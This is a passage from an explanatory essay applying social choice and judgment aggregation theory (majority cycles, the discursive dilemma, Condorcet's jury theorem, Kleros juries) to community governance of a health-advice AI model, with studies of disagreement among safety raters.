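Cycles are rare because voters' preferences are far from random. People tend to like parties less the further those parties are from their own ideology, so few voters put a centrist party last. In the Netherlands in 2017, the three leading parties in pairwise comparisons were close enough for a cycle to seem likely. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by 15, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 8. But reversing both results would have required many more people to rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only about 5%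 of respondents ranked them that way.

A DAO may lack this protection. If a few large holders cast most of the votes, one unusual ranking can create a cycle. Three blocs, any two of which can outvote the third, have 216 possible combinations of rankings of three options. Twelve of these form a cycle, so if every combination were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be 5.6%. The chance rises with more options. Real members don't choose their rankings at random, but they may not have anything like a left–right scale for judging medical advice.

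Cycles are especially likely when members divide something up. Arrow expected inconsistency to be very likely if people cared only about their own consumption. Suppose the community has $90,000 to test the model, and each of the three blocs cares about a different danger:

| Plan | Overdoses | Drug interactions | Doses for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| B | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
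| C | $65,000 | $0 | $25,000 |

Plan B beats plan A because the first two blocs get more money for the danger they care about. Plan C beats plan B with the votes of the first and third blocs, and plan A beats plan C with the votes of the second and third.

Theorists also disagree about how much Arrow's theorem matters. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that it makes government by the will of the people an incoherent idea. Most theorists today are less pessimistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they now study the trade-offs between different procedures, an approach that the economist Amartya Sen championed.

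An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that requiring guarantees for every possible case can be too pessimistic, because it rules out methods that work well on realistic data. Arrow later remarked, "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." This is a good reason not to give up on collective decisions, but it is less reassuring when members have an incentive to create the bad cases, for example by adding options or misstating their rankings.

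Some political scientists see cycles as a protection for minorities, because a bloc that loses one vote can join a later majority. In the 40/35/25 example, no bloc is permanently shut out. But frequent policy changes can be dangerous in a health-advice model, since a parent who got dosing advice last month may be refused it tonight.

The community can limit the damage by agreeing in advance how to break a cycle. For example, it could collect full rankings, follow the majority on every pair when the results are consistent, and ignore the smallest majority when three options form a cycle. This would violate independence only when there is a cycle, and nobody could pick the winner by choosing the order of votes. In the 40/35/25 example, the smallest majority is the 60% who prefer refusal to answering freely, so the model would answer freely despite their preference.

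## Contradictory verdicts when harm has several conditions

Majority cycles need at least three options, so a community can avoid them by asking a single yes-or-no question. Asking several yes-or-no questions can fail when the questions are connected, as they are in most definitions of harm.

Suppose the health-advice community appoints a panel of three to review individual answers. Under its rules, an answer is harmful if people are likely to act on it and the damage would be serious if they did, and not otherwise. The model has told a user that a herbal sleeping remedy is safe to take with a common painkiller, and the panel members judge this answer as follows:

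| Member | Likely to act on it? | Serious damage? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but majorities accept both conditions and reject the verdict that follows from them. This can happen because A and B accept the first condition while A and C accept the second, so only A accepts both.

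Adding conditions can make the contradiction worse. If the rules also required that a safer answer was available, and each member rejected a different condition, a majority would accept each of the three conditions even though no member thought the answer harmful.

### From courts to other groups

Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, drew attention to the difficulties courts face when several judges decide together. In their later example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and three judges vote as A, B and C do. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions similar observations by the French mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem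 the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that has to reach a position on connected questions.

The problem matters less when members are only expressing preferences. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three friends choosing a restaurant, where nobody needs to know whether they chose it for the food or the short walk. A judgement is different because it is meant to be correct for everyone. If B and C disagree about how dangerous a drug combination is, at least one of them is wrong, and a user who took the combination can reasonably ask what the panel believed.

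### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked whether some other way of combining judgements would avoid the problem. They consider a group of at least two people and a list of statements that includes two basic ones, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgements must be complete (she accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts any statement on the list that follows from others she accepts). The group's judgements must meet the same three standards, and the method of combining them must meet three conditions:

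| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided each member's own judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. |
| Anonymity | If members swap their sets of judgements, the result stays the same. |
| Systematicity | The group's judgement on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement. |

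The theorem is that no method can do all this.

The panel example proves the result for three people. Let P be "people are likely to act on the answer" and Q be "the damage would be serious". Two members accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation. But it has not accepted P, which follows from "P and Q".

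A larger panel with an odd number of members can be built by adding pairs in which one person accepts both conditions and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the same argument applies. A panel with an even number of members can split equally over "P and Q", and must then accept either both the statement and its negation or neither.

Nothing in this proof depends on a threshold of one half. Requiring two-thirds support, or any other share, for every statement fails too.

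Token-weighted voting violates anonymity whenever members hold different numbers of tokens, but it still guarantees consistent verdicts on the panel's questions only if one member decides everything. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) dropped anonymity and kept the other requirements. They showed that, for a wide class of connected questions, the only methods left copy one member's judgements on everything or reverse them all. Reversing fails for the panel's questions, since reversing B's judgements would mean judging an answer harmful although nobody was likely to act on it.

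Dietrich and List also connected the subject to Arrow's theorem. They replaced systematicity with two of Arrow's conditions, independence and weak Pareto (here called unanimity), applied to single statements instead of pairs of options. Unlike systematicity, independence lets a group use different rules for different statements. If the statements are connected richly enough, only a dictatorship meets both conditions and always gives complete and consistent results. Rankings consist of yes-or-no statements connected in this way, such as "Warnings are better than refusal", and a consistent ranking limits which of them can be true together. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows as a special case.

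This second result does not apply to the panel, because its three questions are not connected richly enough. If the panel accepted a condition, or the verdict, only when every member accepted it, it would find that neither condition held and that the answer was not harmful. These findings are consistent, and no member would be a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the court case among those that leave only dictatorship under independence and unanimity, but this rule is a counterexample. However, any member could prevent a finding of harm, so a developer with a seat on the panel could clear every answer the model gave.

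### Voting on the conditions or on the verdict

The panel's verdict is "harmful" if it votes on the conditions and derives the verdict from them, but "not harmful" if it votes only on the verdict. Both procedures avoid the contradiction by giving up systematicity, but the choice between them determines the verdict.

Voting on the conditions misses fewer harmful answers than voting on the verdict, but wrongly flags more safe ones. Anyone who thinks an answer harmful accepts both conditions, so a majority for the verdict is also a majority for each condition. A vote on the conditions therefore flags every answer that a vote on the verdict would flag, and some others. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with all errors independent. A vote on the conditions then flags about 80% of answers that meet both conditions, and a vote on the verdict about 70%. For answers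 that meet only one condition, the figures are about 9% and 7%. Voting on the conditions is better if missing a dangerous answer is much worse than withholding a safe one.

This advantage depends on the rules joining the conditions with "and". Suppose they instead called an answer harmful if it could cause an overdose or a dangerous interaction. If B saw only the overdose risk, C saw only the interaction risk and A saw neither, two of the three would think the answer harmful. But a majority would reject each condition, so a vote on the conditions would clear the answer. Whoever drafts the definition can therefore influence the verdicts without sitting on the panel.

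Yes-or-no votes on conditions also don't record how sure each member is. If A is 60% sure of each condition, and her reasons for the two are independent, she should be 36% sure that both hold. All three members would then think the answer is probably harmless, but it would still be judged harmful if they voted on the conditions. Kornhauser and Sager use a similar example, about a costly policy against global warming, to argue that neither procedure is always more accurate.

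Voting on conditions is easier to manipulate than voting on the verdict. B thinks the answer is harmless, so she can falsely vote that people are unlikely to act on it. The first condition then fails by two votes to one, giving B the verdict she wanted. According to *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, voting on conditions is safe from such strategies only if members care about the reasons the group adopts. If they care only about the verdict, the two procedures are strategically equivalent. Here, B and C would both reject whichever conditions they needed to, and the panel would clear the answer, as it would in a vote on the verdict.

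In a direct vote on the verdict, a member who cares only about the verdict has no reason to lie. But the vote gives the panel no collective view on the conditions. B thinks the damage would be minor, while C thinks nobody would follow the advice. A developer cannot tell from the result whether the model can give the same answer about a stronger painkiller, and anyone who later writes an explanation can choose either B's reason or C's.

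Pettit prefers to settle the reasons first, arguing that a group may impose a decision on people only if it has committed itself to reasons they had a chance to contest. Kornhauser and Sager reply that people are sometimes surer of a conclusion than of any argument for it. An experienced poisons nurse may recognise a dangerous answer before she can say which part of the definition it meets. Her experience makes her judgement evidence, although other people have little way to check it.

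### Deciding questions in a fixed order

The panel could also take the questions one at a time and let earlier decisions limit later ones. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this "priority-to-the-past". The majority decides each question unless earlier decisions already imply an answer. The results are always consistent, but they depend on the order:

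| Order | Likely to act? | Serious damage? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, seriousness, verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes (implied) |
| Likelihood, verdict, seriousness | Yes | No (implied) | No |
| Seriousness, verdict, likelihood | No (implied) | Yes | No |

Whoever sets the order can choose both the verdict and which finding is recorded against the majority's view. A developer worried about lawsuits would probably prefer the second order, because the panel would record that the damage was not serious even though two of its three members believe it was.

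Fixing the order in advance stops people from choosing it case by case, but they can still vote falsely. In the first order, for example, B can still deny that people are likely to act on the answer. List proves that a group cannot keep its verdicts from depending on the order if its method must handle every combination of judgements, treat members equally and settle every question.

### Choosing the consistent judgements closest to the votes

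Another approach comes from computer science, where programs have to combine databases that contradict one another. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, adapted it to group decisions by excluding inconsistent results from the start. A simple version counts how many individual judgements differ from each consistent set of judgements and chooses the set with the smallest total.

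For the panel, three sets tie, so a tie-breaking rule decides whether the answer is harmful. Ties are less common in larger groups. Suppose the whole community votes, and members with 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes agree with A, B and C respectively:

| Consistent set | Differences, panel of three | Differences per 100 community votes |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, serious, harmful | 4 | 120 |
| Likely, not serious, not harmful | 4 | 130 |
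| Unlikely, serious, not harmful | 4 | 150 |
| Unlikely, not serious, not harmful | 5 | 180 |

The community finds the answer harmful. In effect, it overrules the smallest of the three majorities, the 60% who voted "not harmful". A community can similarly break a majority cycle by ignoring the smallest majority.

This method has no fixed order to exploit and treats the verdict like any other question. But if the 35% bloc falsely says that people are unlikely to act on the answer, the majorities become consistent and the answer is judged not harmful. Whoever writes the questions can also change the verdict. Suppose she adds "Should the model stop giving this answer?", which every member answers in the same way as the question about harm. This gives the verdict twice the weight, so the totals in the last column become 180, 170, 190 and 220, and the answer is no longer judged harmful.

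### Leaving questions open or giving one person the last word

A community can keep its judgements consistent by being willing to leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that with k questions, judgements stay consistent if the community accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, which is two-thirds for the three questions here. The community would accept that people are likely to act on the answer, which has 75% support, and leave the other two questions open. The model would still have to do something in the meantime, so whoever chose its default behaviour would have decided what it does.

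List and Pettit also discuss giving one person authority to resolve contradictions, subject to appeal. This person would have no power when the majority verdicts were consistent, so the arrangement is much less dangerous than letting the largest token holder decide everything. But they would decide many of the cases in which people most disagree about why an answer is harmful.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest that judges discuss the case and then hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use. But members who know one another's views can predict the result of each procedure, so B and C would choose a vote on the verdict because they would win it. A community would do better to choose the procedure for each type of question before any case comes up. For instance, it could vote on the conditions when an answer concerns lethal doses, where a missed danger might kill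 someone, and on the verdict when an answer concerns mild side effects.

### When similar cases come up later

Groups also have to reconcile their decisions with earlier ones, which is easier if the members stay the same. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager imagine three judges with different theories of free speech. The judges uphold a ban on misleading advertisements but strike down bans on leaflets and on companies taking part in referendum campaigns, each by a different majority. No judge agrees with all three results. But if the same cases returned and the judges kept their views, the court would decide them the same way. Kornhauser and Sager call this consistency. The court may still lack what they call coherence, which requires its decisions to follow from a unified set of principles.

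A decentralised community may lack both because different people vote each time. Suppose 60% of its members think an answer is harmful, and the community draws a new panel of three at random for each case. A panel will find the answer harmful about 65% of the time, so two panels that review identical answers will disagree about 46% of the time. With panels of 101, they would disagree only about 4% of the time, but far more people would have to study each case.

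Even if no two cases are identical, the reasons for different decisions can conflict. Following an example in *The Many as One*, suppose the community adopts three policies in a year:

- In January, the model stops answering questions about lethal doses, because users act on its answers and ignore warnings.
- In June, it drops warnings about minor side effects, because users neither act on its answers nor read warnings.
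- In September, it starts giving doses for infants with a warning, because users act on its answers and read warnings.

Each policy might be sensible on its own, but together they rest on contradictory beliefs about users, unless the community has evidence that people behave differently with different kinds of question.

### Precedent and written reasons

One remedy is to treat earlier decisions as precedents that guide or constrain later ones. This makes decisions more predictable but gives more power to whoever votes first. If the holders of 5% of tokens decide the first case about infant doses, the holders of the other 95% may find the question already settled. A member who wants a permissive policy could bring an unusually harmless case first and cite it as a precedent later.

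Precedent can also preserve mistakes. In a 1970 case about rented housing, the American judge J. Skelly Wright departed from established landlord law to make it consistent with the law on other contracts. Kornhauser and Sager use the case to show that following past decisions can conflict with making the law coherent. A health-advice community would face this conflict whenever new research showed that a dose was more dangerous than an earlier panel had believed. The community should then change its policy, even though users would get different advice than before.

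Written reasons help later voters tell a justified change from an arbitrary one. But a panel that votes only on the verdict may have no shared reason to write down. For example, after B and C clear the herbal remedy, a new panel considers an answer that would certainly cause serious damage if anyone followed it. C's reason, that people are unlikely to act on such advice, might still apply, but B's would not. Courts have this problem too. According to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023), the US Supreme Court has in recent years used four different accounts of which part of a decision binds later courts.

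Kornhauser and Sager argue that a court deciding one case at a time can keep its decisions coherent if the judges all try to do so and agree on what coherence requires. If they disagree, each can aim for coherence and still think the result incoherent. Precedent may therefore work least well in communities whose members have very different ideas of harm.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, uses both remedies. Under the Board's charter, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law. In one case, the Board agreed with the removal of a post that compared ethnic Serbs to rats. In another, also recorded by CYRILLA, it found that a post containing homophobic slurs fell under an exception to the hate speech policy,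 because the post discussed other people's abusive use of the words and itself used them positively. These decisions might look contradictory without the published reasons, which let a reader see a distinction and test it on the next case.

This does not show that precedent has made the Board more consistent. To find out, researchers would have to compare many similar cases decided with and without precedent. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a trend towards an inconsistent view of free expression in the Board's decisions, but that opinion concerns which principles are right as well as whether the Board follows them.

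### Inconsistency as a price of shared control

Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, notes that with a single judge, voting on the conditions and voting on the verdict always give the same result. He thinks the paradox casts doubt on the belief that courts with several judges are wiser. However, a single judge can be consistent and still be wrong. If A alone decided every case and overestimated the danger of common painkillers, she would keep refusing parents useful advice without ever contradicting herself.

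Kornhauser and Sager conclude that perfect integrity, meaning complete agreement between a group's reasons and its decisions, is impossible for groups. They also doubt that legislatures should pursue it regardless of the consequences. Legislatures usually pass one law at a time, and members often support the same law for different reasons. Forcing them to agree on the reasons first could block a law that most of them want.

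On this view, some inconsistency is acceptable in exchange for shared control. The argument is strongest when only the members' reasons conflict. If some members want the model to refuse questions about lethal doses because they fear suicides, and others because they fear accidents, they can adopt the policy without settling which danger is greater. The argument is much weaker when two parents ask the same question on the same day and only one is told that the dose is dangerous. The community needs one current policy on what the model tells people about a dose, even if members disagree about why it is dangerous.

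## Disagreement about harm and the reliability of juries

A panel's verdicts should be right as well as consistent. A larger panel can correct individual members' mistakes, but disagreements about values may not involve a mistake.

### How much people disagree

Most safety datasets use three to five raters per conversation, too few to show much about disagreement. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each rater answered 16 questions on dangers, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". After the researchers dropped 19 careless raters, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The raters' majority verdict differed from that of safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most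 of these cases, the experts were stricter. They alone judged 30% of all the conversations unsafe, while the raters' majority alone judged 4% unsafe.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 AI models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and the participants scored the models' answers. Americans who saw the most popular model's answer next to three others chose it only 45% of the time. Picking a model by the ratings of 100 white Americans tended to leave other Americans less satisfied than picking it by the ratings of a representative sample of 100 Americans. But PRISM measures what people like, which is not always what they consider harmless.

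In newer studies, researchers ask people about harm directly. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100. Requests linked to self-harm, crime or danger to children got higher ratings than those linked to psychological or social harm. People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One such request was for the objects that academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. The health-advice community's questions about lethal doses are similar, since either a researcher or a person in crisis might ask them.

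The raters' personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while features of the requests explained 27%. This is partly because the requests ranged from harmless to extremely harmful, which left a smaller share of the variation for traits to explain.

The pattern was similar for pictures. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 raters, evenly spread over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, judged 1,000 AI-generated images. Agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so people probably agree more about ordinary images. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white one was 0.57. These gaps are real but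 modest, since 0.5 would mean no difference.

There is less evidence on differences between countries. *D3CODE* (2024) found that regions disagreed more about the offensiveness of remarks about groups such as Muslims, Christians and transgender people than about randomly chosen remarks. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed seven countries about using AI for emotional support. Trust and perceived benefit were highest in the UK and the US and lowest in the Netherlands. The survey did not measure harm, but people who see little benefit in an answer will presumably accept less risk to get it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences in five countries varied much more than the default answers of AI models. A community that votes only on a model's usual answers may therefore never see the answer some members want.

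### Facts, values and the meaning of a guideline

Disagreements about harm can have different causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example from the health-advice community | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How often do users follow the model's advice? | Better evidence |
| Values | Is quick advice for parents worth a slightly higher risk of overdoses? | Discussion, then a vote |
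| Meaning of a guideline | Does a ban on "encouraging self-harm" cover stating a lethal dose without comment? | Clearer wording |

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate the causes of disagreement in the DICES data by working out which features of a conversation led each rater to call it unsafe. Some raters misunderstood the task and called conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about something harmful. The guidelines didn't clearly cover either case.

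Raters' judgments sometimes differed by social background. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education judged the reply unsafe, while those with less education judged it safe. They may have disagreed about whether tea is a safe remedy or about whether a chatbot should give medical advice at all. Oesterling and colleagues concede that disagreement caused by unclear wording is hard to separate from disagreement caused by conflicting values, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

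AI models also read the same rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and asked five other models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, usually reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of these instructions helped. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found only moderate agreement among three AI evaluators on whether answers followed OpenAI's Model Spec (0.42, again on a scale where 1 is perfect).

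Sometimes a case lacks the information jurors need to judge it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls this "impossibility" and distinguishes it from unclear instructions. For example, if a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight, adding jurors doesn't make their judgment of the answer more reliable.

Experts don't necessarily agree more than the public. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on different aspects of the replies, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. Agreement was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches, which put the most weight on safety, on keeping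 the person engaged, or on cultural background. The sample is too small to show how common each approach is, but the results show that professional training doesn't guarantee a shared standard.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The 1785 book in which Condorcet described majority cycles also contains the classic argument for large juries. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and each of n voters independently chooses the right one with probability p. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

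$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (p³) or if exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)). If p is 0.6, the total is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. If p is 0.4, the total is 0.352.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
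| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to jurors who vote independently between two options, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, that probability falls towards 0.

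Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that there is a right answer, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, that voters' errors are independent, and that everyone votes for the answer they believe is right. Any of these assumptions can fail. Voters may do worse than chance where common sense misleads them, for instance if most assume that a herbal remedy is safe because it is natural. Their errors aren't independent if they rely on the same source or the same AI model.

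The theorem best suits the factual parts of a harm judgement. There is a correct answer to whether the health-advice model gets more than one dose in 200 wrong, and the community can estimate p by giving jurors old cases that pharmacists have already checked. Applying the theorem to values is disputed. If one member thinks quick advice is worth the added risk and another doesn't, it isn't clear that either is mistaken, so p may have no meaning. People who believe in moral truths can reply that a majority might tend to get those right too. But nobody can check whether p is above one half for a moral question, and if it is below, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

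A community could instead ask jurors to judge which policy most users would accept after hearing the arguments. That question has a factual answer, although a policy most users would accept may still be unfair to the rest. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar choice in AI training, where developers can treat conflicting ratings as noisy measurements of one truth or as evidence that people hold different values.

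The DICES results fit the first interpretation badly. If each of about 100 raters independently had a 60% chance of being right about every conversation, the majority should have been right about 98% of the time. Yet it agreed with the experts on only 66% of the conversations. It seems more likely that the two groups had different standards for what counts as unsafe than that the experts were often wrong or the raters shared blind spots. Random errors would probably not have made the experts stricter so consistently.

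### How a Kleros jury works

Kleros is a service on Ethereum that pays strangers to settle disputes, and ETHOS proposes courts of this kind for AI agents. According to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023), Kleros opened in 2019 and had settled more than 1,500 disputes by the time of that paper. The disputes were over matters such as insurance, payments held until a job was finished, and which entries belonged on a list.

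*Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, summarises how Kleros works. People who want to be jurors stake Kleros's token, PNK, in a court that handles a particular kind of dispute. For each case, the system draws jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stakes. The jurors vote, and the option with the most votes wins. Jurors who chose it receive the fees and some of the tokens staked by those who didn't.

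Although paying every juror the same amount would be simpler, anonymous jurors who don't care about the result could then vote at random without reading the evidence, as *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out.

Kleros' *KIP-87* proposed a court in 2026 with a minimum stake of 1,400 PNK and a fee of 7.2 units per juror in a currency whose unit is meant to be worth one dollar. The court's alpha, which a proposal on the governance site Goverland defines as the share of the minimum stake that a juror can lose for a minority vote, would be 0.48. If three jurors split two to one, the dissenter would lose 672 PNK, and the other two would get 336 PNK each and divide the $21.60 in fees.

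We can see what this rewards by writing R for the gain from voting with the majority, L for the loss from voting against it, and q for the probability that the majority chooses "harmful". On average, voting "harmful" earns qR − (1 − q)L, and voting "harmless" earns (1 − q)R − qL. The difference is

$$(2q - 1)(R + L)$$

so a juror who cares only about money votes "harmful" whenever q is above one half. Her own opinion of the answer matters only as evidence of what others will say. Larger rewards and penalties give her a stronger reason to predict the others correctly, but they don't give her any separate reason to be right.

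### The focal-point argument

Supporters of Kleros argue that predicting the majority leads jurors to the truth. Their argument draws on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people will each receive $1,000 if they meet in New York tomorrow, but they can't agree on a place or time beforehand. Many people would go somewhere famous, such as Times Square, at noon. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. Supporters argue that the true or fair answer is the focal point in a dispute, so jurors who want to match one another will look at the evidence and vote honestly.

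Hochgürtel and Eidenmueller (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, object that people rarely go to court over something obvious. They add that a focal point can be false, since jurors who expect others to share a prejudice or misconception have a financial reason to vote in line with it. Jurors who only try to predict one another also have no reason to exchange arguments, as a panel of judges does to test its views.

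The first objection is weaker for simple cases. A dishonest seller may dispute a plain fact in the hope of getting away with it, and many of Kleros's cases are about whether an entry meets written rules. For the health-advice community, the question "Did the model state twice the dose printed on the box?" has a strong focal point. The question "Is it harmful to tell an adult the lethal dose?" might have one too, but that focal point would be whatever jurors expect other token holders to think.

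### The p+ε attack and appeals

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described in 2015 how someone could bribe such a jury without paying anything. In the simplest version, jurors earn p for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises p plus a small amount ε to anyone who votes his way and loses.

Suppose a health-advice juror earns $10 for voting with the majority and loses $5 for voting against it. A developer whose model gave a dangerous answer wants the verdict "harmless". He promises $16 to every juror who votes "harmless" if the majority finds the answer harmful:

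| Juror's vote | Majority says "harmful" | Majority says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | $10 | −$5 |
| "Harmless", no bribe | −$5 | $10 |
| "Harmless", with the promise | $11 | $10 |

The developer's promise makes voting "harmless" pay better, whatever the other jurors do. If all the jurors vote that way, "harmless" wins, the condition for the bribe isn't met, and the developer keeps his $16. A smart contract could hold the money in advance, so jurors wouldn't have to trust him.

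Appeals make the attack harder. According to *Accord*, each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one, so panels grow from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. Kleros also pays jurors in earlier rounds according to the final ruling, so winning over the first panel isn't enough. After three appeals, the developer would need $640 to pay all 25 jurors on the earlier panels and up to 15 of the last 31. But he still pays nothing if the attack works at every stage, so appeals increase the money he must put at risk more than the amount he can expect to spend.

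Some jurors will refuse the developer's bribe out of honesty, or because a scandal would lower the value of their tokens. Jurors could also arrange for 15 of the 31 to vote "harmless" and collect the bribe while the other 16 outvote them, but this would be difficult for strangers to coordinate.

Someone also has to pay for the appeal. At $7.20 per juror, a panel of 7 costs about $50 and a panel of 15 costs $108. A developer can easily afford either to protect a product, but a parent who wants to challenge one bad answer may not bother.

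### Evidence on accuracy and concentration

The evidence that paid juries find the truth is weak. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that truth was the focal point for jurors remained a conjecture. Settling a large number of cases does not show that the verdicts are right. Measuring the error rate would require disputes with independently known answers, and those are likely to be the easy ones.

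Kleros has since reported many cases in which jurors seemed to follow earlier votes instead of judging for themselves. These cases came from its busiest court of 2025, where jurors could see votes as they came in. Copying violates the jury theorem's assumption that jurors vote independently. If two jurors copy the first, a unanimous verdict from all three reflects only one person's judgement.

Kleros' *May 2026* (2026) announced a proposal for a parallel court where jurors would submit sealed votes and reveal them later, as some other Kleros courts already require. This should reduce copying within a panel, but jurors on an appeal can still see how the previous panel voted. According to Kleros, near-unanimous first-round votes became the focal point for later rounds. An appeal is then a poor check on a first-round mistake, even with many more jurors.

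Concentration of stake matters because large holders are more likely to be drawn as jurors. The table for the jury theorem also gives the chance that one person controls a jury, if she can be drawn more than once or stakes from several accounts. With 40% of the stake in a court, she has a 35.2% chance of filling at least two of three seats, and an appeal to 31 jurors reduces her chance of a majority to 12.9%. With 60% of the stake, the same appeal raises her chance from 64.8% to 87.1%. Larger panels therefore protect the community only as long as nobody holds most of the stake. If someone does, members can move to a copy of the system as a last defence, much as Steem's users moved to Hive.

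There is little direct evidence on how concentrated Kleros's juries are. The Kleros Cooperative, which develops the system, holds PNK tokens itself but says in *KIP-81* that it stays neutral and doesn't stake them in the court. Large holders can also affect verdicts by voting with their tokens on the policies that jurors apply.

Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, sends disputed results to the holders of a token called UMA, whose votes are weighted by their holdings, rather than to a randomly drawn jury. *Accord* reports that in March 2025 one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market. With 25% of the stake in a Kleros court, the same participant would have had about a 16% chance of controlling a panel of three and almost no chance of controlling a panel of 31.

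### What paying for agreement does to minority views

Suppose 70% of the health-advice jurors think a herbal remedy is safe to take with a common painkiller. A poisons nurse on a panel of three knows the combination is dangerous and knows what most of the others believe. If the other two vote honestly, she will be in the majority 91% of the time if she votes "harmless" but only 51% of the time if she votes "harmful". With a reward of $10 for voting with the majority and a penalty of $5 for voting against it, she would earn an average of $8.65 by voting against her own judgement and $2.65 by following it. On an appeal panel of 31, an honest vote would lose her almost $5 on average.

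Under ordinary majority voting she would probably lose as well, but her dissent would be on record. If all of the 30% who see the danger make the same calculation, the paid jury will be unanimous, and the community won't find out that they were worried.

Some indirect evidence suggests that predicting other people's views hides differences between groups. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man fell from 0.55 on the first question to 0.52 on the second, and the equivalent probability for Black and white raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The raters weren't paid to agree, so the experiment doesn't show what effect paying for agreement would have. Raters also expected others to see more harm than they saw themselves. This suggests that paid juries could be too strict as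 well as too permissive, refusing harmless requests because each juror expects the others to be cautious.

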